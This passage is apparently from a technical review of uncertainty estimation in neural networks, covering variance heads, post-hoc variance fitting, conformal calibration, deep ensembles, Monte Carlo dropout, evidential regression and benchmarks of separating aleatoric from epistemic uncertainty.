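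The paper proves that both penalties are necessary in an idealized version that penalizes the roughness of the mean and precision functions. If only the mean is penalized, the precision can still rise sharply wherever the mean curve passes through a data point. If only the precision is penalized, the mean can pass through every point, and a flat precision, which has no roughness to penalize, can then grow without limit.

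Useful settings lie in a fairly narrow region between these extremes, and the fits can change abruptly at its edges. A search over two penalties is expensive, so the paper rewrites the loss as

ρ·NLL + (1 − ρ)·(γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²)

where ρ is the weight on fitting the data and γ is the mean's share of the penalty. Both lie between 0 and 1. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023), found well-calibrated models along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which leaves only one number to tune.

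Jordahn and colleagues object that tuning of this kind is often infeasible for very large models. They also argue that large networks often predict new data better when they fit the training data completely, so limiting how closely the mean fits in order to protect the variance estimate may be a mistake.

*Variational Variance* (2020) proposes a Bayesian repair. The network outputs a distribution over the precision instead of a single value, and the loss penalizes this distribution for moving far from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which precisions are plausible in advance. According to Stirn and colleagues, a well-chosen prior discourages both the tiny variances that come with collapse and the huge ones that lead to neglect. If the precision follows a gamma distribution, averaging over it turns the normal distribution for the target into a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier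 tails.

In the comparison by Seitzer and colleagues, Student's t methods, with or without priors, generally had better likelihoods than the β-NLL but less accurate means. On some small datasets, though, the methods with priors were at least as accurate, probably because the prior limited overfitting. These methods are also harder to implement. They need random sampling during training, and one variant roughly doubled the training time.

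### Fitting the variance afterwards

The method that Jordahn and colleagues propose leaves the training of the mean alone and adds the variance later:

1. Train an ordinary network with squared error, then freeze it.
2. Pass the hold-out data through the network and store the features of each layer.
3. For each layer, fit a linear variance head (a weighted sum followed by softplus) to the hold-out data with the NLL.
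4. Average the predicted normal distributions. They all have the same mean, so the variance of the result is the average of the variances.

This is close to the second of Nix and Weigend's three phases, but it uses all layers, restricts the heads to linear ones and omits joint training at the end. The hold-out data protect against collapse because the network has not fitted them. The mean's gradients never involve the variance, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one lacks.

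The comparison covered ten molecular properties from QM9, the ages of people in face photographs (UTKFace) and two tabular datasets. For fairness, Jordahn and colleagues corrected the scale of the competing methods' variances on the same hold-out data. The table gives the test NLL (lower is better) for three of the 13 targets. U₀ is the internal energy of a molecule at absolute zero.

| Method | QM9, U₀ | Face age | California Housing |
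|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −2.85 | 3.43 | 0.663 |
| Plain NLL | −2.93 | 3.37 | 0.546 |
| Natural parameters | −2.98 | 3.41 | 0.596 |
| β-NLL | −2.86 | 3.32 | 0.434 |
| Faithful regression | −2.32 | 3.60 | 0.494 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | −3.46 | 3.25 | 0.519 |

On U₀, the gap of 0.53 between the new method and the plain NLL means that the new method gave the test values a density about 70% higher (as a geometric mean). On U₀ and three related energy properties, only the new method's variances differed usefully between molecules.

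The β-NLL did clearly better than it on California Housing and marginally better on Year. The β-NLL was also ahead on the polarizability of molecules (−1.40 against −1.04), although the mean-only network had trained poorly there and its results varied a lot between runs. Faithful regression, which had looked best in 2022, often did worst. On some targets, its errors were larger for molecules with lower predicted uncertainty. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that its variance head lacks useful features, because it is attached to a last layer that learned only the mean.

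The new method needs little hold-out data. With only 200 hold-out points, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, it beat all the jointly trained networks on U, the internal energy at room temperature. This depended on averaging over layers. A head on a single layer, or one head for all layers together, was often much more sensitive to the amount of hold-out data.

Because the network stays frozen, the method also works for models that are impractical to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two large chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules. With 10,000 hold-out molecules, the test NLL fell from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. Once the features are stored, fitting takes about an hour on an ordinary processor. Two Bayesian methods fitted to the last layer on the same hold-out data did much worse. Both scored about 0.26 for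 UMA, and they scored 0.14 and −0.40 for AllScAIP. The results show that these models' errors are partly predictable from their features. Since retraining either model was impractical, there is no comparison with jointly trained mean-and-variance networks, which might have done better.

A good NLL on familiar data doesn't guarantee that the predicted variance will give a useful warning on unfamiliar data. Jordahn and colleagues tested how well the variance separated QM9 molecules from those of another dataset, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For U₀, the plain NLL scored 0.91 and the new method 0.71. For the energy of the highest occupied orbital, the plain NLL scored 0.68 and the new method 0.87.

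### How serious is the neglect of badly fitted points?

Jordahn and colleagues were surprised to find little sign of neglect in their experiments. They trained every network until its mean stopped improving on hold-out data, then rescaled the variances. Networks trained with the plain NLL predicted face ages as accurately as those trained with squared error. On four energy properties, their average errors were 4 to 7% higher, which may reflect the same problem but is much less severe than the failures Seitzer and Stirn had reported.

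They suggest that the earlier networks stopped training too soon. Many engineers stop training when the validation NLL is lowest. If the variances start to collapse while the mean is still improving, the validation NLL rises and training ends before the mean is fully fitted. The poor fit then looks like an optimization failure.

This may explain some of the earlier results, but not the sine curve, which the plain NLL had not fitted after a hundred times as many updates as squared error needed. A difference between the problems seems a more likely explanation. A straight line through that curve leaves an error variance of up to about 0.08, and the noise variance is 0.0001, so the fitted stretches could get up to 800 times the weight of the others. Seitzer and colleagues also found that larger networks did better. The networks on QM9 could fit nearly all of their training points, and a network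 that does so hasn't left a region of the training data poorly fitted.

Neglect therefore looks like a real fault that depends on the problem, and the risk looks greatest when the noise is very small compared with the signal and the network is small or slow to learn. In any case, it is useful to run the comparison that Stirn and colleagues recommend, which is to train the same network without the variance head and see whether its mean is more accurate. If it is, using the β-NLL or fitting the variance afterwards can recover most of the lost accuracy.

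### Correcting the variances on hold-out data

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted variance by the same factor. The factor that minimizes the NLL is the average of r²/σ² over the held-out data. If this average is 9, the errors are typically three times as large as predicted, and all intervals should be three times as wide.

*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It sorts the hold-out points by predicted variance and fits the closest never-decreasing curve to their squared errors. If four points in order of predicted variance have squared errors of 1, 4, 2 and 9, the fitted values are 1, 3, 3 and 9, because the 4 and 2 are out of order and are replaced by their average. The method can stretch some parts of the range and compress others, but it can't reverse the ranking of two inputs.

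In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, the more flexible isotonic correction did about as well as a single factor on most targets and worse on face ages. There, the plain NLL network had a test NLL of 3.86 with the isotonic correction and 3.37 with the single factor. With about 2,400 hold-out photographs, the isotonic curve had partly fitted the noise in the squared errors.

*Conformal prediction* corrects the interval directly and doesn't assume a normal distribution. For a 95% interval from 199 hold-out points, an engineer sorts the absolute errors and takes the 190th smallest, q. The interval for a new input is μ ± q. If the new case and the hold-out cases come from the same source in random order, the interval contains the target with a probability of at least 95%, however bad the network is. These intervals all have the same width, but the *locally adaptive* version divides each absolute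 error by its σ before sorting and uses the interval μ ± qσ. The variance head then determines the relative widths, and the hold-out data determine the overall scale.

The advantage over a single variance factor appears when several confidence levels matter. The table gives average coverage over the 13 targets for networks trained with the plain NLL.

| Intended coverage | One variance factor | Locally adaptive conformal |
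|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.3% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

A few very large errors raise the average of r²/σ², so the single factor makes the 80% intervals too wide. The 99% intervals are still too narrow because the normal distribution has too little weight in its tails. The conformal method uses a separate multiplier for each coverage level.

### Average coverage and coverage at each input

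Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over inputs. Intervals that always contain the target for 95% of inputs and never for the other 5% still have 95% coverage. In the earlier example with two noise levels, the constant-width conformal interval is again ±4.9, which is too wide for the quieter half of the inputs and too narrow for the noisier half.

The locally adaptive version can fix this only to the extent that the variance head is accurate. Coverage is correct at every input only if the ratio |r|/σ has the same distribution at each one. If the head predicts the same standard deviation for both halves, every interval is again ±4.9. More hold-out data would determine the multiplier more precisely but wouldn't change this result.

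Hold-out data can't confirm the coverage at a single input, because in most datasets each input occurs once, and its one target is either inside the interval or outside it. Engineers can only check coverage over groups, such as the tenth of cases with the widest intervals or all cases from one town. A group may have the right coverage overall even though coverage is too high in some subgroups and too low in others, so engineers should choose groups based on the decisions that depend on the intervals. For example, a radio planner who uses narrow margins at some sites needs to know the coverage for those sites.

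## How is noise in the data separated from uncertainty about the model?

A correction fitted on hold-out data is only reliable for inputs that resemble that data. For unfamiliar inputs, an engineer needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which a single two-headed network doesn't provide. The loss fits the predicted variance to the squared errors at the training inputs, which don't measure how much the prediction would change if the network were trained again on other data. Far from the training inputs, the network has no errors to learn from, so its predicted variance is an extrapolation and may be too high or too low.

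The usual way to separate noise from model uncertainty is to compare several networks that all fit the training data reasonably well. If their predictions for an input differ, the training data do not determine the right prediction for that input.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose that somebody picks one of these plausible networks at random and then draws a target from its predicted distribution. A network with weights w predicts a mean μ_w and a variance σ²_w at this input, so the expected square of the target is σ²_w + μ_w². Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the total variance:

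Var(y) = E[σ²_w] + E[μ_w²] − (E[μ_w])² = E[σ²_w] + Var(μ_w)

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses the law of total variance to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part.

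For example, five networks might give these predictions for the same input:

| Network | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.20 |

The variances average 0.25, which is the aleatoric part. The means average 4.0 and differ from that average by −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The squared differences average 0.02, which is the epistemic part. The total variance is 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.98 to 5.02, barely wider than with the noise alone. If the means were ten times as far apart at an unfamiliar input, the epistemic part would be 2.00 and the interval would be almost three times as wide.

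Five networks give only a rough estimate of the epistemic part. If the means predicted by all the networks that training could produce are normally distributed, the variance estimated from five of them can be an eighth of the true value or nearly three times the true value.

The formula also misses any error that all the networks share. If all five means are 1 too low, they still agree, and the epistemic part is close to zero. When such an error occurs on the training data, the variance heads include it in their predicted variance, so the formula counts this model error as aleatoric uncertainty.

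Depeweg and colleagues showed that separating noise from epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about the model) can help an engineer choose which data to collect next. They trained a network on 750 points in three clusters, with noise that varied with the input. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would help most, but total uncertainty did not single out those gaps. They then let the network choose new points for 150 rounds. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty instead of total uncertainty raised the predicted probability density of new test values by about 14% (geometric mean). The increase was about 84% on a simulated control problem, but there was almost no difference on a third problem, where epistemic and total uncertainty varied in similar ways. Their networks represented noise with an extra random input instead of a variance head, but the same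 reasoning applies to a network with mean and variance heads.

### Deep ensembles

The simplest way to get several plausible networks is to train several. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five two-headed networks, each trained on the whole dataset with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They combine the five predictions into one normal distribution with the overall mean and total variance from the formula above. They also tried *bootstrapping*, which trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample of the same size as the dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks usually do better with more data.

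When the networks are all trained on the same data, they differ only because of randomness in training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates this from the variation that would come from drawing a different dataset. For example, five straight lines fitted to the same 25 points by least squares are identical, so their disagreement is zero, although the fitted slope may well differ from the true slope by 0.1. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend bootstrapping for models like this, which have only one best fit. Neural networks have many good solutions, so different starting weights lead to different functions, but the amount they differ isn't a direct measure of how uncertain the function remains given the data.

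Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, with better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks. This advantage shrinks when the individual networks are properly calibrated. The main drawback is that an ensemble of five networks needs five times the computing and storage of one.

### Monte Carlo dropout

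Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, originally to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass through the network uses different units and gives a slightly different prediction. Under certain assumptions, these passes approximate draws from a Bayesian *posterior*, the distribution that describes how plausible different weights are given the data.

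Kendall and Gal combined this method with a variance head in 2017. Their network estimated the depth of every pixel in a photograph, with dropout at a rate of 0.2 after each convolutional layer. They ran each photograph through the network 50 times. With ŷ_t and σ̂²_t for the mean and variance from pass t, and T passes, the predicted variance is

Var(y) ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ((1/T) Σ ŷ_t)² + (1/T) Σ σ̂²_t

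The first two terms together are the variance of the means, and the last is the average noise variance. The 50 passes could make prediction up to 50 times slower, while the variance head added almost nothing to the running time.

Kendall and Gal then measured how each part of the uncertainty changed as the training set grew. They trained on a quarter, half and all of Make3D's 400 training photographs, and tested on other Make3D photographs and on indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2.

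| Training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | Not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | Not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The two variances behaved as their definitions imply. On the Make3D photographs, the epistemic variance fell by 64% as the training set grew, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed. The fully trained network also had a higher epistemic variance on the unfamiliar indoor scenes, but not a higher aleatoric variance.

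The sizes of the variances are less convincing. If they are in the same units as the squared errors, the total variance for the fully trained network is about 3.3, compared with a mean squared error of 15. The epistemic variance on indoor scenes also fell by two thirds when the training set grew, even though the added photographs were all from Make3D. The network may have become better at judging depth indoors, but there are no error figures for the indoor scenes to confirm this.

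In the same study, networks that modelled only one kind of uncertainty ranked pixels in much the same order, whichever kind they modelled. Kendall and Gal suggest that the modelled kind partly compensates for the missing one. An average that changes in the expected direction therefore doesn't show that the two kinds are separate at each pixel.

Monte Carlo dropout has since fallen behind ensembles. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, its forward passes all stay close to one solution, so it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. The uncertainty estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers often choose for other reasons. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation in such cases, because a posterior has to depend on the data.

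### Class probabilities

A classifier outputs a score, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities already represent noise in the labels. If identical images are labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, the right output is 50% for each.

Kendall and Gal nevertheless gave the classifier a mean and a variance for every logit, so that it could reduce the influence of noisy labels as a regression network does. There is no known exact formula for the average of softmax over normally distributed logits, so they used sampling, which Valdenegro-Toro calls *sampling softmax*:

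1. Draw a value for each logit from its normal distribution.
2. Apply softmax to the drawn values.
3. Repeat many times and average the probabilities.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability given to the correct class. Sampling takes little compute because it repeats only the last step, not the whole pass through the network.

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. If the difference is exactly 2, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If the difference has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, the probability falls to about 0.78. This variance lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.49 when the label is the second class, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.25 when the label is the first. A higher variance therefore reduces the average loss only if surprising labels are common enough.

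However, a logit difference of exactly 1.24, with no variance, also gives a probability of 0.78. The labels at an input only show how common each class is, and many combinations of logit means and variances produce the same class probabilities. The spread of the targets determines the variance in regression, but the logit variance in classification depends partly on how the network generalizes between inputs, so it measures noise less directly.

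An engineer can include epistemic uncertainty by running several networks or dropout passes and splitting the variance of each logit with the same formula as before. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) converts each part into probabilities and measures their *entropy*, which is zero when one class is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The logit variances add up to the total variance, but the two entropies don't add up to the total entropy because softmax is not linear.

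Depeweg and colleagues also describe a method that estimates epistemic uncertainty without logit variances. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. If two networks both give a class a probability of 0.5, both entropies are 1 bit and the difference is zero, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.92 bits.

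Kendall and Gal's classification results were less clear than their depth results. For a network trained to label street scenes, the average aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 on familiar scenes to 0.264 on indoor ones, although they concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. The epistemic logit variance rose about ninefold, so it was still the better indicator of unfamiliar data.

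### One network with four outputs

Ensembles and dropout both need several predictions for each input. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, tried to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass. Their network doesn't output one mean and one variance but a distribution over possible means and variances:

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν) and σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, and the estimates follow from them:

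- The prediction is γ.
- The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1).
- The epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)), which is the aleatoric variance divided by ν.

The output ν works like a count of imaginary observations that support the mean. With γ = 4, ν = 12.5, α = 3 and β = 0.5, the aleatoric variance is 0.25 and the epistemic variance is 0.02, the same values as for the five networks above.

Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for the target, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να). The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of this distribution plus a penalty, λ·|y − γ|·(2ν + α), where λ is a constant the engineer chooses. The penalty discourages the network from outputting strong evidence where its errors are large.

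On each of nine small benchmark datasets, the method had the best NLL or tied for it, and it took about a quarter as long as an ensemble of five to make a prediction. Its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were also higher outside the range of its training data. But NLL only scores the combined forecast, so these benchmarks don't show whether the method correctly separates noise in the data from uncertainty about the model.

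Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the loss cannot determine the division. The likelihood depends on β and ν only through the width, so one can change as long as the other compensates. With α = 3, these outputs all give exactly the same distribution for the target:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
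|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The data can determine the total uncertainty, but not how much of it is noise and how much is uncertainty about the model (epistemic uncertainty). The penalty doesn't solve this, because it always pushes ν down. If training continued long enough, the network would classify nearly all the uncertainty as epistemic, whatever the data.

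Meinert and colleagues then looked at why the method often works anyway. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 3. Large errors early in training pushed ν down quickly, and the push weakened as the fit improved. The final value of ν therefore mostly reflected how fast the network had learned each region. Learning tends to be slower where the function is hard to fit, so the estimate can be a useful warning, but its size has no statistical meaning. The aleatoric standard deviation was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 instead of 3, while the width of the t-distribution was close to 3.

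They proposed using that width as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as a relative indicator of epistemic uncertainty. They also divided the error in the penalty by the width, so that noisy regions would not automatically appear to have high epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledged that these changes don't fix the underlying problem. On a depth-estimation task, the original epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width, and the standard deviation from an ordinary two-headed network could also help detect unfamiliar images.

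*Bayesian Evidential Deep Learning with PAC Regularization* (2019) points out that any method that relies on one fixed set of weights leaves only the aleatoric term, because the variance of the means over plausible weights is zero when there is only one set.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion, mainly for classifiers. Evidential classifiers output a distribution over class probabilities. The paper proves that a wide range of training losses drives this distribution towards a fixed target, whose spread depends on a regularization constant and not on the amount of data. For example, if two classes are equally common at some input and the prior is the usual uniform one, the target has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around the probability of 0.5 when the constant is 0.01, and about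 0.14 when it is 0.1, regardless of the number of training images. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic estimates barely changed as the training set grew and accuracy improved, and the aleatoric estimates changed with the regularization constant.

The theorem doesn't cover the loss that Amini and colleagues use, so the objection by Meinert and colleagues applies more directly to evidential regression. As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Prediction still takes only one pass, and the epistemic part has a clear meaning, but training takes at least as much compute as training an ensemble.

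Supporters of evidential methods have mostly accepted the criticism and made more modest claims. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the estimate for classifiers as *distributional uncertainty*, the spread of the class probabilities under one trained network. They agree that this uncertainty doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) acknowledges that the loss doesn't give the right spread. It uses the method as a heuristic, with early stopping and an extra penalty to keep the spread from collapsing.

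Meinert and colleagues make a similar case for continuing to use evidential regression. If a system only has to hand its most doubtful cases to a person, a score that ranks cases well is enough, and evidential regression provides one with little computation. A deep ensemble is the better choice when the engineer wants to know how much of the variance more data could remove, because the absolute size of the uncertainty estimate then matters.

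## Does the separation hold up when it is tested?

A deep ensemble splits its uncertainty into a part due to noise and a part due to the model. An engineer can act on this split only if the noise part contains little besides noise. There are good reasons to expect the two parts to mix, and most tests have found some mixing, although the amount depends on the task and on how researchers measure it.

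### How model error becomes "noise", and the reverse

The variance head's best output is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. If the noise variance is 0.25 and the mean is off by 1, the head outputs 0.25 + 1² = 1.25, so four fifths of the estimated noise is model error. An ensemble whose networks all share that error gives the same 1.25.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this leak with a deep ensemble trained on the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), with noise of standard deviation x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve oscillates more than seven times and has very little noise. After that it changes slowly, while the noise grows to a standard deviation of 1 at x = 1. Regularization kept the ensemble from learning the oscillations. Its noise estimate there was far too high, and its epistemic uncertainty was low. An engineer would conclude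 that this region is noisy and not worth more effort, although it is where a better model would help most.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that current methods can't include this kind of error in their epistemic estimates, because measuring it requires the true function. Repeated measurements partly solve this problem. Two independent readings at the same input differ only because of noise, so half their average squared difference estimates the noise variance, however wrong the network is. If this estimate is 0.25 and the variance head outputs 1.25, the remaining 1.00 comes from error in the mean. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the term "aleatoric bleed" for epistemic uncertainty that a model wrongly includes in its noise estimate. It is easiest to measure on data without noise, where any predicted noise variance is a mistake.

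A network that has memorized its training data makes the opposite error and underestimates the noise. Its mean curve bends to pass through every noisy target, which leaves almost no error for the variance to account for, so the predicted variance collapses. Networks trained on the same data all fit the same noisy targets, so disagreement between them doesn't reliably reveal the problem either.

That disagreement can also depend on arbitrary settings. Young derives that when every member of an ensemble fits the training points exactly, the ensemble's variance is proportional to α², where α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling α would quadruple the reported epistemic variance with the same data.

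The noise estimate is also unreliable far from the training data. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori trained networks on 1,000 noisy points from x·sin(x), with x between 0 and 10, and examined their predictions between 10 and 15. The standard deviation of the noise grew with x and was about 1.5 times as large at 15 as at 10. Beyond 10, the ensemble's noise estimate stayed flat, while a single two-headed network's kept rising. The single network was closer to the true noise level only by luck, because an estimate that stayed flat beyond 10 would have fitted the training data equally well.

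### Tests on images and other classification data

Valdenegro-Toro and Mori expected the noise estimate to be the same whichever method they used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, because noise is a property of the data. In their experiments, it varied with the method. The loss also affected the ensemble's disagreement beyond x = 10, which was small with the ordinary NLL but grew with the β-NLL.

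Flipout, which learns a normal distribution for each weight and draws new weights for every prediction, gave the oddest result. It estimated almost no epistemic uncertainty, either on the curve or on photographs of facial expressions that it misclassified. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori attribute this to Flipout's variance reduction. However, they had also switched off the prior, which normally keeps the weight distributions from narrowing to single values, and this seems a more likely cause.

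Their comparison relied on plots of one curve and a handful of photographs. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, turned the idea into a numerical test for classifiers with two experiments:

- They trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the dataset grows, and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.
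- They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The aleatoric estimate should rise with the shuffling, and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly the same.

In each experiment, they correlated both estimates with the loss of accuracy. Ideally, the estimate that should respond has a correlation of 1 and the other has 0. Their error score is the average distance of the four correlations from these ideal values. A method that reported its total uncertainty under both names would score 0.5, because it would get two correlations right and two completely wrong.

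The table gives scores averaged over four datasets (two of images, one of wine measurements and one of brain signals). The first column of scores is for classifiers that output a mean and variance for every logit, the closest equivalent of a variance head. The second is for the split based on entropy. DropConnect resembles Monte Carlo dropout but switches off individual weights instead of units.

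| Method | Logit variances | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flipout | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.59 | 0.43 |

With logit variances, every method did worse on average than using the total uncertainty as the estimate of both kinds. The entropy split did better but was still far from separating the two kinds completely. Most estimates responded to the kind of uncertainty they were supposed to measure, but also to the other kind.

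The aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier. This may be due to memorization, because de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes over the smaller datasets. A network that has seen a few examples many times tends to be overconfident, which lowers its aleatoric estimate. Whether the estimate rose or fell also depended on how training began. As accuracy worsened, it fell for an ensemble trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but rose for networks already trained on another image collection.

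The best result came from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Its epistemic estimate was almost unaffected by label noise (a correlation of 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate closely followed the effect of dataset size (0.947). All these figures describe averages over a dataset, so they don't show whether the split is right for a particular image.

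*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) ranked individual ImageNet photographs by each of the two estimates and correlated the rankings. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce both estimates. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. With correlations this high, a user who has one estimate learns little from the other.

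Some correlation between the two estimates is expected, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet and networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. De Jong and colleagues object that correlated estimates are not evidence of failure, because accurate estimates will be correlated if the true uncertainties are. They are right in principle, but the true correlation would have to be much higher than 0.45 to explain the results. The 0.45 figure is open to doubt, though, because it relies on the models' own epistemic estimates.

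In classification, total entropy has a fixed maximum, so when the aleatoric part reaches it, the epistemic part must be zero. Variance in regression has no maximum, so results for classifiers may make two-headed regression networks look worse than they are.

### A regression test with known answers

The most direct evidence on regression comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated new targets, using functions drawn from a known distribution and noise of known size. They could then work out which functions were still plausible given each training set, and so the correct uncertainty at every input. They tested 17 methods on 312 of these tasks.

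Their epistemic target has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = spread of the plausible functions + (prediction − average plausible function)²

The squared term covers the error that an ensemble misses when all its members are wrong in the same way.

Noise was easier to estimate than epistemic uncertainty. Rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, depending on the method. Every method followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than the full target, as expected from the argument about shared errors. Evidential regression was one of the two worst methods. The two best used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training points.

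The estimates were much less entangled than in the ImageNet study. The average correlation was 0.42 between the true noise and the true spread, and 0.36 between the two estimates from a deep ensemble. Natural-parameter outputs, which can stabilize training, raised the ensemble's correlation to 0.53. But a low correlation didn't mean that the estimates were accurate, and the methods ranked differently on correlation and accuracy.

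Rank correlations also don't measure whether the estimates are the right size. A variance head that output five times the true noise variance at every input would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore supports using the estimates to compare inputs, but it doesn't establish that they are close to the true noise variances.

Wizgall and colleagues also examined the popular shortcut of testing epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it is higher on unfamiliar data. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. When the red wines were far from the training data, the methods ranked much as they had in the main benchmark. But when the researchers chose red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the ensemble came first and the two best methods from the benchmark did little better than guessing. How well a method spots unfamiliar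 inputs therefore depends on what makes them unfamiliar, and the shortcut can't replace a direct test.

### Bad estimates or bad categories?

Some researchers think that noise and model uncertainty are well defined but that current methods estimate them badly. Others think the problem lies in the standard measures, or in the two categories themselves.

The case for better estimators assumes that every input has a true distribution of targets, and that the variance of this distribution is the noise, whether or not anybody can estimate it. The obvious way to improve the noise (aleatoric) estimate is to give it information other than the network's own errors. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this for a text classifier by training a separate output explicitly on ambiguity. Removing that output lowered the correlation between the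 aleatoric estimate and its reference values from 0.785 to 0.356, but did not change the quality of the epistemic estimate.

*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It cites a proof that no function of the predicted distribution alone can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, so it learns them with separate parameters and an outside measure of ambiguity. The two estimates were only weakly correlated, at about 0.2, but in the same series of runs, the epistemic estimate's correlation with the model's errors never exceeded 0.03. Using separate parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that both estimates are informative. In regression, the outside information would have to come from something like repeated measurements, which many datasets lack.

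In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticize the entropy measures used for classifiers. They list properties that any sensible measure should have and show that entropy violates some of them. For example, epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance. If somebody knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads equally likely, the entropy split gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.28 bits. If they instead know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the figure rises to 1 bit, even though they know more.

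One defense of the measure is that it was built to give the expected reduction in uncertainty about the next toss from learning the coin's true probability of heads. For the coin with two identical sides, learning that probability would settle the next toss, so 1 bit is correct. The objection succeeds only if "epistemic uncertainty" means general ignorance about the coin.

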